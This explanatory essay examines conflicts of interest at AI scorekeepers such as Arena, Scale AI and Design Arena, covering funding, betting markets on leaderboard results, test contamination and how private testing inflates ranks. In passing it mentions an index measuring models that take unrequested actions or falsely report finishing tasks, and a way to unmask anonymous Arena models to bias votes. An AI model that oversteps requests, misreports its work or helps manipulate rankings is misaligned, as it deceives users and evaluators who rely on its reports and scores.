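# Conflicts of interest in AI benchmarks, leaderboards and forecasting tournaments

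## Who keeps score in AI, and what counts as a conflict of interest?

AI benchmarks, leaderboards and forecasting tournaments are public tests that rank artificial intelligence systems against one another and, in some cases, against people. University groups, charities, start-ups and a few AI developers run these tests and publish the results. Many of these organisations sell services to the companies whose systems they rank, take money from them, or employ their former staff. These ties are conflicts of interest, meaning that they create a risk of influence over the scores. Showing that a tie has actually distorted a score requires separate evidence.

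A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, adds that a benchmark normally gains its standing because a community of researchers adopts it as a shared way to compare models. SWE-bench, which measures programming skill, is a typical example. The model receives a real bug report or change request from an open-source software project and has to write a patch, which is a change to the code (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). The project's own automated tests then grade the patch.

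A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI systems by their scores. Arena, a company formerly known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, runs one of the best known. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena uses the votes to rate models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and converts the gap between two ratings into an expected share of wins. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) describes public boasting over leads of 5 to 20 points, although under the standard formula a 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of the time.

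In a forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. *ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on a regularly updated set of 1,000 such questions and compares them with human forecasters. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A program generates the others from databases on subjects such as armed conflicts and share prices. Its creators call it a dynamic benchmark, but it works much like an ongoing tournament.

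People who rely on these scores often have no good way to check them. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, treat a score as a stand-in for abilities that a buyer cannot assess directly. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs that found outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Investors watch the scores too, and Dave and colleagues note that investment in high scorers strengthens the incentive to score well. Eriksson and colleagues write that benchmarks will help European Union regulators decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" under the AI Act, a label that brings extra duties. Seven of the eight researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) knew that companies game benchmarks, but a hospital or school choosing a model may not know this.

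### The scorekeeper's jobs

Keeping score involves seven jobs that all call for judgement: choosing the questions, keeping the answers, admitting entrants, running the tests, computing the scores, publishing them and correcting errors.

Whoever chooses the questions decides which skills count. ForecastBench gives its market questions and its database questions equal weight in the overall score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that only some of the market questions resemble the problems real clients bring, such as new geopolitical situations where data are thin. A different mix would favour a different kind of forecaster. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest of its own here. The objection may still be right.)

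Keeping the answers means controlling who sees the questions and the answer key, and when. This is hard because testing a model on its developer's servers sends the questions to the developer. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, cites an estimate that researchers had leaked more than 4 million pieces of benchmark data to closed models such as ChatGPT, in many cases presumably by accident.

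Then the scorekeeper has to decide which systems may enter, in which version and on what terms. Under rules that Arena updated in April 2026, a developer can have an unreleased model scored if it confirms in writing that the public version will be identical. The model must come out within two weeks of the score, or Arena takes it off the leaderboard until it can test the public version. Arena also removes a model if the released version differs from the tested one, so somebody has to judge what counts as a difference.

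Seemingly minor choices in running a test often matter. They include the wording of the prompt, the time limit, the tools a model may use and the number of retries. Cruz and Aji (2026) note in *LLM Olympiad* that reordering the worked examples in a prompt can swing a model's performance. Models also answer differently from one run to the next, so the scorekeeper must decide how many runs to make and how to combine them. Outsiders can seldom retrace these steps. Eriksson and colleagues report a study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, only four of which supplied the scripts needed to replicate the results.

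Turning raw answers into a score involves more choices. In October 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company changed how it measures the way AI agents handle failed computer commands. Simple rules had been flagging some correct tests and empty searches as failures, so Arena replaced them with a language model that judges each case. This is probably more accurate, but harder for an outsider to reproduce than a fixed rule. Many ForecastBench questions take months or years to settle, so the ForecastBench Team (2025) scores market questions against the crowd's current forecast until the outcome is known. An entrant who rightly disagrees with the crowd therefore loses marks in the meantime.

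Arena lets visitors vote on unreleased models under code names. This gives it information about those models that the public lacks, and its policies determine how much of that information appears on the leaderboard.

Correcting a benchmark's errors can change how models rank. Cruz and Aji describe a cleaned-up version of GSM8k, a benchmark of school mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned-up version. In August 2024 OpenAI also released a cleaned-up benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, after human reviewers filtered bad tasks out of SWE-bench. In February 2026 it stopped endorsing SWE-bench Verified as a measure of the strongest models, partly because some tests rejected correct patches, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Ganhotra recounts that in July OpenAI audited the public part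 of SWE-Bench Pro, found about 30% of the tasks broken and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks.

The timing of a correction can also matter. Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events, offers a contract on which company will lead the coding ranking of the LiveBench benchmark on the morning of 31 December 2026. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) that the contract disregards any later revision. A correction made a day late would therefore not change who gets paid.

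### Secret questions and public ones

A test set consists of the questions and reference answers used to grade a model. It is supposed to be separate from the model's training data. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers are included in that data. The model may then be repeating memorized answers when it appears to be reasoning. This can happen without cheating, because developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are posted.

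Eriksson and colleagues describe an early example from 2023, when Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems from a site that hosts programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones. Cruz and Aji cite a more controlled check, in which researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems designed to mirror GSM8k. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k.

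The usual defence is a holdout set, a set of test questions that the scorekeeper hides from developers. If a model does well on the public questions and much worse on comparable hidden ones, memorisation or narrow tuning is a likely explanation.

But outsiders can't inspect a secret test. OpenAI's reviewers found the broken tasks in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro by reading them, and anyone else with the skill could have done the same. If 30% of a secret test were broken, a reader of the scores would have little chance of finding out. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark of business AI systems with a private test set, acknowledges this and describes such a set as "unfalsifiable by the reader". A secret test protects against developers who have seen the questions, but it requires more trust in the scorekeeper, which makes it a bad choice if the scorekeeper has a reason to favour somebody.

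It is also unclear how much keeping benchmarks private improves their scores. Dave and colleagues compared public and private benchmarks in a simulated market of six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. Keeping benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it should be treated only as that.

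Forecasting tournaments avoid part of the problem. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that models cannot have trained on the answers, because nobody knows them when entrants submit their forecasts. The questions can therefore be public. Someone still has to rule on what happened. FutureSearch tested an automated system for settling forecasting questions against an expert's rulings on 100 of them, and the system got four wrong.

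### Conflict of interest, bias, error and fraud

The most careful definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies have long paid the doctors and researchers who judge their products. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence a judgement about a primary one. For a scorekeeper, the primary interest is an accurate and fair comparison. Secondary interests include income, career prospects, recognition and favours to friends, and most of these are legitimate. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, and the National Academies do not claim that it corrupts more than the others.

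By this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it influences anyone. People accused of one often reply that money would never sway them, to which the National Academies answer that outsiders can rarely establish motives. Another common reply is that critics should judge the work and ignore the finances. The Academies answer that the people who depend on a judgement often can't check it, or can do so only after the damage is done. This second answer applies fairly strongly to a benchmark whose questions are secret.

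Bias is a consistent skew in the results. It can exist without a conflict of interest, and a conflict can produce it without bad intent. Bansal and Maini tried to show that second possibility by simulating two firms that both sell training data and rank models. GPT-4o played the experts at one firm and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the experts at the other; the two had nearly equal Arena ratings at the time. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a small model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the two copies on 805 new queries. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 50.7% of the comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge and 39.1% when Claude was, enough to reverse the ranking even though no test questions had leaked. Language models stood in for human experts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real firms, but it is plausible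 that experts prefer answers like the ones they would have written.

An error is a plain mistake, such as the four wrong rulings in FutureSearch's hundred, and even a scorekeeper with no ties to anybody will make some. Fraud is deliberate falsification. When a gift or shareholding has actually distorted a judgement, the National Academies treat that as a different kind of offence, possibly misconduct or a kickback, which calls for different procedures.

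Conflicts also vary in severity. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person judging has wide discretion. The harm is greater when many people depend on the result and nobody independent reviews it. By these criteria, a scorekeeper that grades code with a published set of automated tests has less opportunity to do harm than one that uses hidden questions and its own paid judges, even if both take the same amount of money from the same developer.

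### Four kinds of tie

Four main kinds of ties matter for AI scores. In the simplest, the ranked companies pay the scorekeeper. Bansal and Maini discuss Scale AI, which sold training data and listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on its private leaderboards, though they saw no sign of favouritism in those rankings. Arena has the same kind of tie because it sells evaluation services to model developers.

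A developer can also fund or own a test on which its models compete. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. In such cases, the developer's access to the questions is a greater concern than its funding.

Some scorekeepers compete in contests whose rules they write. A company that sells AI systems and publishes a benchmark of such systems is in a similar position, whether or not the benchmark includes its own product. *IBIB* was written entirely by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells business AI systems and funded the study. The paper discloses this, and also that the vendors it tested had no chance to reply before publication.

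The last kind of tie is personal. Staff may hold shares in an AI company, have worked for one, or hope to work for one, and donors may have invested in one. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that much of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent testing, has such ties. He says that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support the evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He documents these connections but does not show that any of them changed a result, which he says is beside his point. He is concerned with whether the public has reason to trust the arrangement. To judge that, he borrows a test from METR, a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests developers' models). METR asks its staff to consider whether a reasonable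 outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if the full details of their conflicts were published.

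## Who pays the scorekeepers, and who profits from a score?

AI developers pay several of the companies that rank their models. Venture capital firms own shares in some of those companies and gain when the rankings become more influential. Bettors also have a financial interest, having traded more than $200 million of contracts on which developer or model will come first. Arena's finances are the best documented and have changed quickly.

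### Arena's move from campus to market

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders had noticed that early open models' benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well the models held a conversation. According to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), a summary of an interview with co-founder and chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos, the founders attracted their first voters by handing out Amazon gift cards on campus. At one point the site was down to about 30 users a day.

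LMArena's first outside money came as grants. Angelopoulos says in Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* (2026), a podcast interview, that the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia both gave grants. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz also set up a legal entity for the team and told them they could walk away if they did not want to start a business. The team considered staying academic or becoming a non-profit, but decided that neither would bring in enough money.

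They announced the company in April 2025. Arena, then called LMArena, admitted that it hadn't "fully worked out the business model" but expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations that would help them develop models faster. So the companies on the leaderboard were its likely customers from the beginning. A month later Arena raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million, according to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

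Arena started charging in September 2025, when it launched AI Evaluations. The service offered customers detailed evaluations based on Arena users' feedback, samples of that feedback for auditing the results, and guaranteed delivery dates. Angelopoulos compares it to a full-body scan, with separate results for areas such as mathematics, coding and long conversations. Developers pay according to the number of "battles", the head-to-head comparisons that visitors vote on. Voters get free use of the models instead of payment. Sacra contrasts this with Mercor, which charges developers $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and other professionals to grade answers.

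Arena's annualised revenue, which scales up a recent period to a full year, had reached $30 million by its next funding round in January 2026. The round raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In June, Angelopoulos announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had passed $100 million. The announcement doesn't break revenue down by customer, but a few leading model developers probably account for much of it. Only a handful of companies train leading models, and Felicis, a venture firm that co-led the January round, wrote that the “world’s leading model developers” use the service.

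These customers also have more leverage than subscribers would. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that they pay for what they use, so the $100 million is not recurring revenue in the usual sense. A developer unhappy with Arena could order fewer tests next month.

In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors. Salesforce Ventures and Dell Technologies Capital also took part, as did earlier backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Felicis.

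In the notes to its podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, TechCrunch calls OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Arena's "backers" and asks whether taking their money is a conflict of interest. "Backers" probably means customers rather than part-owners, because none of the three is on the October list of investors or on the list that SiliconANGLE (2026) gave for the January round. Arena is indirectly linked to two of them through its venture investors. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in March 2025.

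Arena also pays the developers. Every time a visitor asks a question, Arena pays for two models to answer it, and Angelopoulos told Latent Space that this is the main use of the company's funds. He said the developers give Arena the same standard enterprise discounts any other customer would get. A special discount would amount to a payment that never appeared in Arena's revenue.

### What Arena gives away and what it sells

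Visitors can use the site and read the leaderboard for free. Angelopoulos calls the public leaderboard a "charity" and says nobody can pay to have a model listed or removed. When LMArena launched the paid service, it promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promised to reserve a sizeable share of comparisons for public and open-source models, keep important datasets public, and offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions.

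The summary of the Latent Space interview also calls the leaderboard a loss leader, something a shop sells at a loss to bring customers in. That is probably more accurate than "charity". Developers want Arena's analysis because the leaderboard is famous, and they cite their ranks when they launch new models.

Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* also points out that the paid service uses the same voter community and voting process as the free leaderboard. A developer that buys detailed results can therefore learn what Arena's voters like before it releases a model, although how much such private testing raises a model's rank is a separate question. Arena had already run more than 300 tests of unreleased models by April 2025, five months before the paid service began.

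Arena responds to these concerns by arguing that its business depends on neutrality. In its April 2025 announcement, it called neutrality and community trust "essential to the success of our business". According to TBPN Digest's summary of a January 2026 interview, Angelopoulos said that accepting even a nine-figure sum from a developer in exchange for first place would destroy the company's entire value. Midha made a related case to investors in *Investing in LMArena* (2025), arguing that no business will stake its future on AI systems evaluated only by their makers.

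With the October funding, Arena also released an Alignment Index, which is meant to show how far models depart from what people want. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the index checks whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely reports that it has finished a task. Arena argued in its announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. In the preliminary ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Nothing in the ranking suggests that anybody paid for a place. But buyers may treat a safety ranking as a kind of clearance, so a skewed one could do more harm than a skewed ranking of chat answers.

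### Design Arena and Artificial Analysis

Design Arena, which ranks models by votes on visual work such as web pages, has a similar but more concentrated conflict. Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* states that Design Arena's main paying customers are the AI developers whose models it ranks. They buy access to the leaderboard and its data, and a console that shows how their models are performing. Design Arena's terms also let it share users' typed input with developers, who can use it to improve their models.

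Design Arena pairs models at random, hides their names from voters, publishes its settings, and marks a score as preliminary until enough votes are in. These safeguards make it harder for voters to favour a brand, and they let outsiders check part of the process. They constrain the operator much less, because it still decides which models to add and when. Sacra concludes that the controls help but leave the incentive in place.

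Artificial Analysis seems to be selling something different. In the Latent Space interview, Angelopoulos, who runs a competitor but was friendly about the company, described it as a team of consultants who independently rerun public benchmarks and turn the results into reports. The podcast's host recalled the company's founders saying they wanted to be the Gartner of AI, after the research firm that advises companies on buying technology. Artificial Analysis also runs some voting contests. In its video contest, voters judge clips made in advance, whereas Arena's voters write their own requests.

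If Artificial Analysis earns most of its income from companies choosing between models, it has a good commercial reason to be accurate, because a client that picks the wrong model on its advice loses money. Income from model developers would give it the same problem as Arena. It could easily have both kinds of client, so the label "consulting" doesn't establish how large its conflict is.

### Scale AI and the data it sells

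Scale AI's main business is supplying the human-written and human-graded examples that developers use to train models. It also ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards, using questions it keeps secret and experts it hires. Bansal and Maini argue that companies involved in training models should not grade them. Only part of their argument depends on people at Scale being motivated by money.

A firm that sells a developer both training data and evaluations has a reason to write tests that favor that client's strengths. Developers may spend more with the firm in the hope of a better ranking, which smaller developers can't afford to do. Bansal and Maini don't mention it, but a flattering score would also advertise the training data, since a client whose model does well has apparently bought good data.

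The questions in a firm's tests may also resemble the tasks in the training data it sells, because the same staff decided what a good task looks like. Training on that data would then prepare a client's model for the test even if nobody leaked a question. Bansal and Maini note that Google trained its Gemma models on conversations from Arena to raise their Arena rating. Arena was not selling training data at the time, but the case shows how useful data that resembles a test can be.

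The graders may overlap as well. Experts who spend months writing example answers for a client may then favor the client's model because it answers in the same style. Bansal and Maini simulated this effect with two language models as the experts. The same model received an Elo rating of 1003 with the judge whose answers it had learned from and 959 with the other judge. That 44-point difference is more than twice the size of leads that developers have publicly boasted about. Bansal and Maini call this the mildest case, in which both firms act in good faith and no inside information reaches the client.

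There is a reasonable case for letting Scale do both jobs. A firm that already employs experts in many fields can write harder questions than most university groups could afford, and keeping the questions secret protects against contamination. Scale's clients, such as OpenAI and Cohere, also compete with one another for first place, which limits favouritism towards any one of them. This competition does not protect developers that buy no data from Scale, and it limits favouritism less if one client spends far more than the others.

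Bansal and Maini suggest two remedies short of separation: a published statement of financial ties, and barriers between departments like those that banks use to keep their advisers away from their traders. Neither would do much about the experts' tastes unless Scale also used different people for the two jobs. (Maini had a tie of his own to the market he was criticising, which the paper discloses: he worked at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data.)

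Scale's position has since become more awkward. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in a deal that valued Scale at about $29 billion. Meta also hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. The fact that Scale serves competing clients is much less reassuring when one of those competitors owns nearly half the firm. The stake alone is not evidence that Scale has favored Meta's models.

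Scale expanded its rankings three months after the deal. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by the votes of contributors in more than 100 countries and breaks the results down by region, profession and age. Scale says voting is voluntary and unpaid, and that contributors see free access to expensive models as a perk. Because ordinary users vote, Scale's experts have less discretion than on the older leaderboards. But the problem of shared tastes would return if many of the voters also do paid training work for Scale.

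### Betting on first place

Some people profit from a score without making models or rankings. The rival exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket offer monthly contracts on which AI model is best, and settle them using Arena's text leaderboard. A contract pays $1 if it wins, so its price is a rough estimate of the probability. On 24 November 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 97% chance that Google would finish the month first.

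The two exchanges ask slightly different questions. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) sets out the rules for December:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What the bettor picks | A named model | A company |
| Time of the check on 31 December | 10 a.m. Eastern time | Noon Eastern time |
| Column of the leaderboard | Rank (UB) | Rank |
| Tie-breakers, in order | Higher score, more votes, earlier release | Higher score, including unrounded digits; then alphabetical order of company |

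Kalshi and Polymarket both use the leaderboard without "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as answer length and formatting. Kalshi uses Rank (UB), which ranks one model below another only if the gap between them exceeds the margin of error, so several models can share first place and the tie-breakers may decide who gets paid. If Arena's site is down at noon, Polymarket waits until it comes back.

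Small events at Arena can therefore change which bets pay out. If a new model took the lead at 11 a.m. on 31 December, Polymarket could pay out on one company and Kalshi on another company's model. Something similar happened in October 2026, when Google won on Polymarket but none of the three models listed on Kalshi finished first. On 24 November the top three models were all Google's, with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523. The 11-point gap between the first two could decide whether a Kalshi contract paid out, but it made no difference to Polymarket bettors because both models were Google's. Under the standard Elo formula, a model with an 11-point lead would win about 52% of comparisons with the runner-up.

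DeFi Rate's monthly figures for August 2025 to October 2026 add up to about $202 million of trading on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. The busiest month was December 2025, with $36 million on Polymarket alone. By October 2026, Polymarket's monthly volume had fallen to about $4 million. These sums overstate what bettors stood to win or lose, because trading volume counts a contract again whenever somebody resells it. They are still large compared with an ordinary start-up salary, and one person with good information could take a useful share.

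Several groups could have such information. Arena's staff can see how an unreleased model is doing with voters, and they know when the company plans to add a model or change its method. A developer's employees know the release date and, if the developer has paid for a test, the result. Contractors and investors may hear some of this too. Any of them could bet before the public leaderboard changed.

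A bettor might also try to change the ranking. Bansal and Maini showed that a visitor to Arena could ask the two anonymous models who they were before voting, and then vote for a favourite. Sacra reports that only votes cast in the anonymous mode count towards the official ranking, but this rule alone does not stop someone from unmasking a model in that mode. A manipulator would need many votes, because Arena has collected more than 82 million in total. However, a newly added model has far fewer, and a small shift in the ranking would be worth most in a close race at the end of the month.

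The best-known suspicions of insider trading on AI concern bets on when a model will be released. In December 2025 The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. The article described growing suspicion that the owners of such accounts work at the companies involved or have private information about them. It also reported that more companies were making sure their bans on trading with confidential information covered prediction markets.

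The trades and profits are on record, but not who held those four accounts or what they knew. OpenAI releases models often, so someone guessing from public hints could have won the same money. The bets were on a release date, which Arena does not control, so they are not evidence that anyone traded on an unpublished Arena score. They do show that people will bet on events that some insiders know about in advance, and that outsiders cannot easily tell from the trades whether a winner had leaked information or was lucky.

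### How far reputation protects a score

Arena's claim that cheating would destroy its business deserves to be taken seriously. Its valuation depends on people believing the leaderboard is honest, and a proven sale of first place would probably end that belief within days. The developer that bought the place would also gain little, since the rank would be worthless once the sale came out. Credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the borrowers they rate, have relied on the same argument, but how well it has held up is disputed.

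The argument is stronger against crude fraud of this kind than against small favours, because a scorekeeper's reputation suffers only from what people find out about. A scorekeeper might show a large customer's model to voters a little sooner, give the customer more detailed feedback, or resolve a doubt about the model's settings in the customer's favour. Confidentiality makes such favours hard to spot. When Latent Space asked about Arena's tests of unreleased Meta models, Angelopoulos said that the company could not disclose all the details. Promising customers confidentiality is normal, but it means that outsiders have to take part of Arena's neutrality on trust.

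Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* argues that even the appearance of bias could hurt Arena with both its visitors and its customers. However, the customers' interests are mixed, since every developer wants the leaderboard to be credible but would also welcome a little help for its own model. Those most likely to lose from such help are buyers who rely on the free rankings and small developers that buy little or nothing from Arena, and neither group can withhold much of its revenue.

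Sacra believes that customers can quickly switch to another evaluator if they suspect commercial influence. But according to The Next Web, Arena lost its only direct competitor in March 2026, when Yupp, another start-up that let the public compare models, closed after raising $33 million. Calling Yupp the only competitor is a slight overstatement, because Scale and Design Arena also rank models by votes, though developers don't cite their leaderboards as routinely. Arena would also still rank the models of a developer that left in protest.

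In April 2025 a group of researchers published a paper accusing Arena of giving a few large developers an unfair advantage through private testing. Arena rejected the accusation and pointed to factual errors in the paper, some of which the researchers corrected. Within a month Arena had raised $100 million, and a little over a year later it had $100 million in annualised revenue. Customers and investors may have looked into the dispute and sided with Arena, or they may not have cared much as long as the leaderboard stayed famous. The growth fits both explanations, so we can't conclude from it that the market would punish real favouritism.

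Reputation has even less effect on bias that nobody notices. If Scale's experts honestly prefer the style of answer they have been teaching, fear of a scandal won't change their votes, because they don't think they are doing anything wrong. Concern for the company's reputation also may not restrain an individual whose interests differ from the company's. An employee who bet on an unpublished score would keep all the winnings, while most of the damage from being caught would fall on the employer and its shareholders.

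## How much can private testing raise a model's rank?

A developer can test several variants of a model on Arena under code names and publish only the one that scores best. If the variants are equally good, luck typically inflates the published score by 10 to 20 points, enough to raise a model several places where scores are close. New votes remove that error. If some variants are better than others, the developer can gain more than 20 points and keep most of the gain, because Arena's voters do prefer the chosen variant. A dispute over private testing that broke out in April 2025 was largely about whether this lasting gain is fair when a few developers test many more variants than everyone else.

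### How votes become scores

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that rates competitors by who beat whom. The expected share of wins follows from this formula:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the lead in points. With no lead, the chance is 50%. With a 20-point lead, 10^(−0.05) is 0.891, so the chance is 1/1.891, or about 53%. A 100-point lead gives 64%. The 400 is a convention from chess that sets the size of a point and doesn't affect the order of the models.

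A program finds the scores that make the votes visitors cast as likely as possible. This method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, whereas a simple win percentage would overstate the ability of a model that happened to face weak ones. It can also compare two models that have never been matched against each other, as long as they have faced some of the same opponents.

Giving each model a single score is a simplification. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. They attribute this to voters judging near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The scores are therefore more reliable for ranking unrelated models than for comparing a new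 version with the old one, which is what a developer most wants to know.

Scores also become more precise as votes accumulate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the paper that started the dispute, puts the standard deviation of a score for evenly matched models at about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. About two-thirds of measured scores fall within one standard deviation of the true value.

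### The best of N tests

Suppose a developer enters N identical copies of a model under different code names. Different visitors vote on each copy, so the scores scatter around the same true value. The highest score stays below a given level only if all N scores do. A level that one copy stays below 90% of the time will hold all of ten copies only 35% of the time, because 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.35. Adding this effect up over every possible level gives the expected error in the highest score:

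expected excess = σ × ∫ [Φ(t) − Φ(t)^N] dt

Here σ is the standard deviation of one copy's score, and Φ(t) is the probability that a normally distributed score falls below the true value plus t standard deviations. The integral runs over all values of t and comes to 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

| Copies tested | Expected excess, 1,200 votes each (σ = 10) | Expected excess, 3,000 votes each (σ = 6.3) |
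|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

The first few copies bring most of the benefit. Going from one copy to ten adds 15 points in the middle column, and the next 17 copies add only five more.

This calculation assumes that each copy's luck is independent of the others'. That assumption would be poor on an ordinary benchmark, because every variant answers the same questions and closely related variants tend to get the same ones wrong. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) gives illustrative cases in which 27 related variants needed the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Relatedness should reduce the effective number of variants less on Arena, where each variant gets its own questions and voters.

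Twenty points gained by luck could lift a model about seven places near the top of Arena's leaderboard. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model had a 58% win rate against the model in twentieth place. Under the formula above, that is a gap of 56 points, or about three points per place. Such a gain could also change which model ranks first, since only 16 points separated the first model from the third on 24 November 2026.

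Hays and colleagues also simulated the effect of entering extra copies of a model. They treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as true, generated artificial votes, and recorded the best rank among each model's copies. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. The gains were larger in categories with fewer votes, such as coding. The simulated copies were public, each with its own place on the leaderboard, but the developer benefits from luck in the same way as in private testing.

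To address public copies, they propose making each developer rank its own models in advance. No model could then score higher than one its developer had ranked above it. A developer with two copies would have to name its favourite before seeing the votes. If the other copy scored higher by luck, Arena would cut its score to match the favourite's, so having a second copy would bring almost no advantage.

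Readers should be cautious about small differences in rank even without private testing. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found statistical support for the higher-ranked model's lead in only three pairs.

### What fresh votes remove

Luck in private votes doesn't carry over to new ones. If Arena counted only votes cast after the public release, the expected error would therefore be zero, however many variants the developer had tried. If it keeps the private votes, the error shrinks more slowly. If a model is rated 20 points too high after 1,200 private votes, and every vote counts equally, it is still about 7.5 points too high after 2,000 new votes, because the private votes make up 1,200 of the 3,200 total. Hays and colleagues likewise conclude that new votes protect the ranking from lucky private tests only if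 the private votes are left out.

The gain from choosing a better variant remains after fresh votes come in. Variants of a model usually differ in their training data or settings, and some will suit Arena's voters better than others. Suppose that their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 10. The combined standard deviation is 22.4 points (the square root of 20² + 10²), and the best of 27 variants will score about 45 points above the average one. True differences account for 400 of the 500 units of variance, so on average four-fifths of the gain, or 36 points, is real, and the other nine points are luck that will fade with fresh votes.

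"Real" here means only that Arena's voters prefer the variant. They may like its tone or formatting, and a hospital choosing a model for record-keeping may not care about either. The score would still describe the released model correctly. Arena, then called LMArena, argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". It also said, in a statement reported by The Decoder, that it was a good thing if private testing helped developers match the preferences of millions of people.

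That is a good answer to the charge that the scores are false, but it is less convincing for a small developer that enters one variant and is ranked against the best of another developer's 27. The small developer's variants may be better on average.

### The evidence of private testing

Singh and colleagues also had a conflict of interest. Eight of the thirteen authors, including the first two listed, worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The other five came from universities and a non-profit institute. The paper discloses this conflict and explains that the study began when they suspected LMArena of showing visitors one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They had a reason to find fault, but they also had data that an outsider would have struggled to get.

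They combined several sources covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena's public data left out private tests, so they looked for those by visiting the site with an automated browser. Between January and March 2025 their program entered 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who they were. (Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the rankings.)

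The answers pointed to 64 private models from ten developers. On the main leaderboard, Meta had 27, Google had ten and Amazon had seven. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. Singh and colleagues found no private models from university laboratories.

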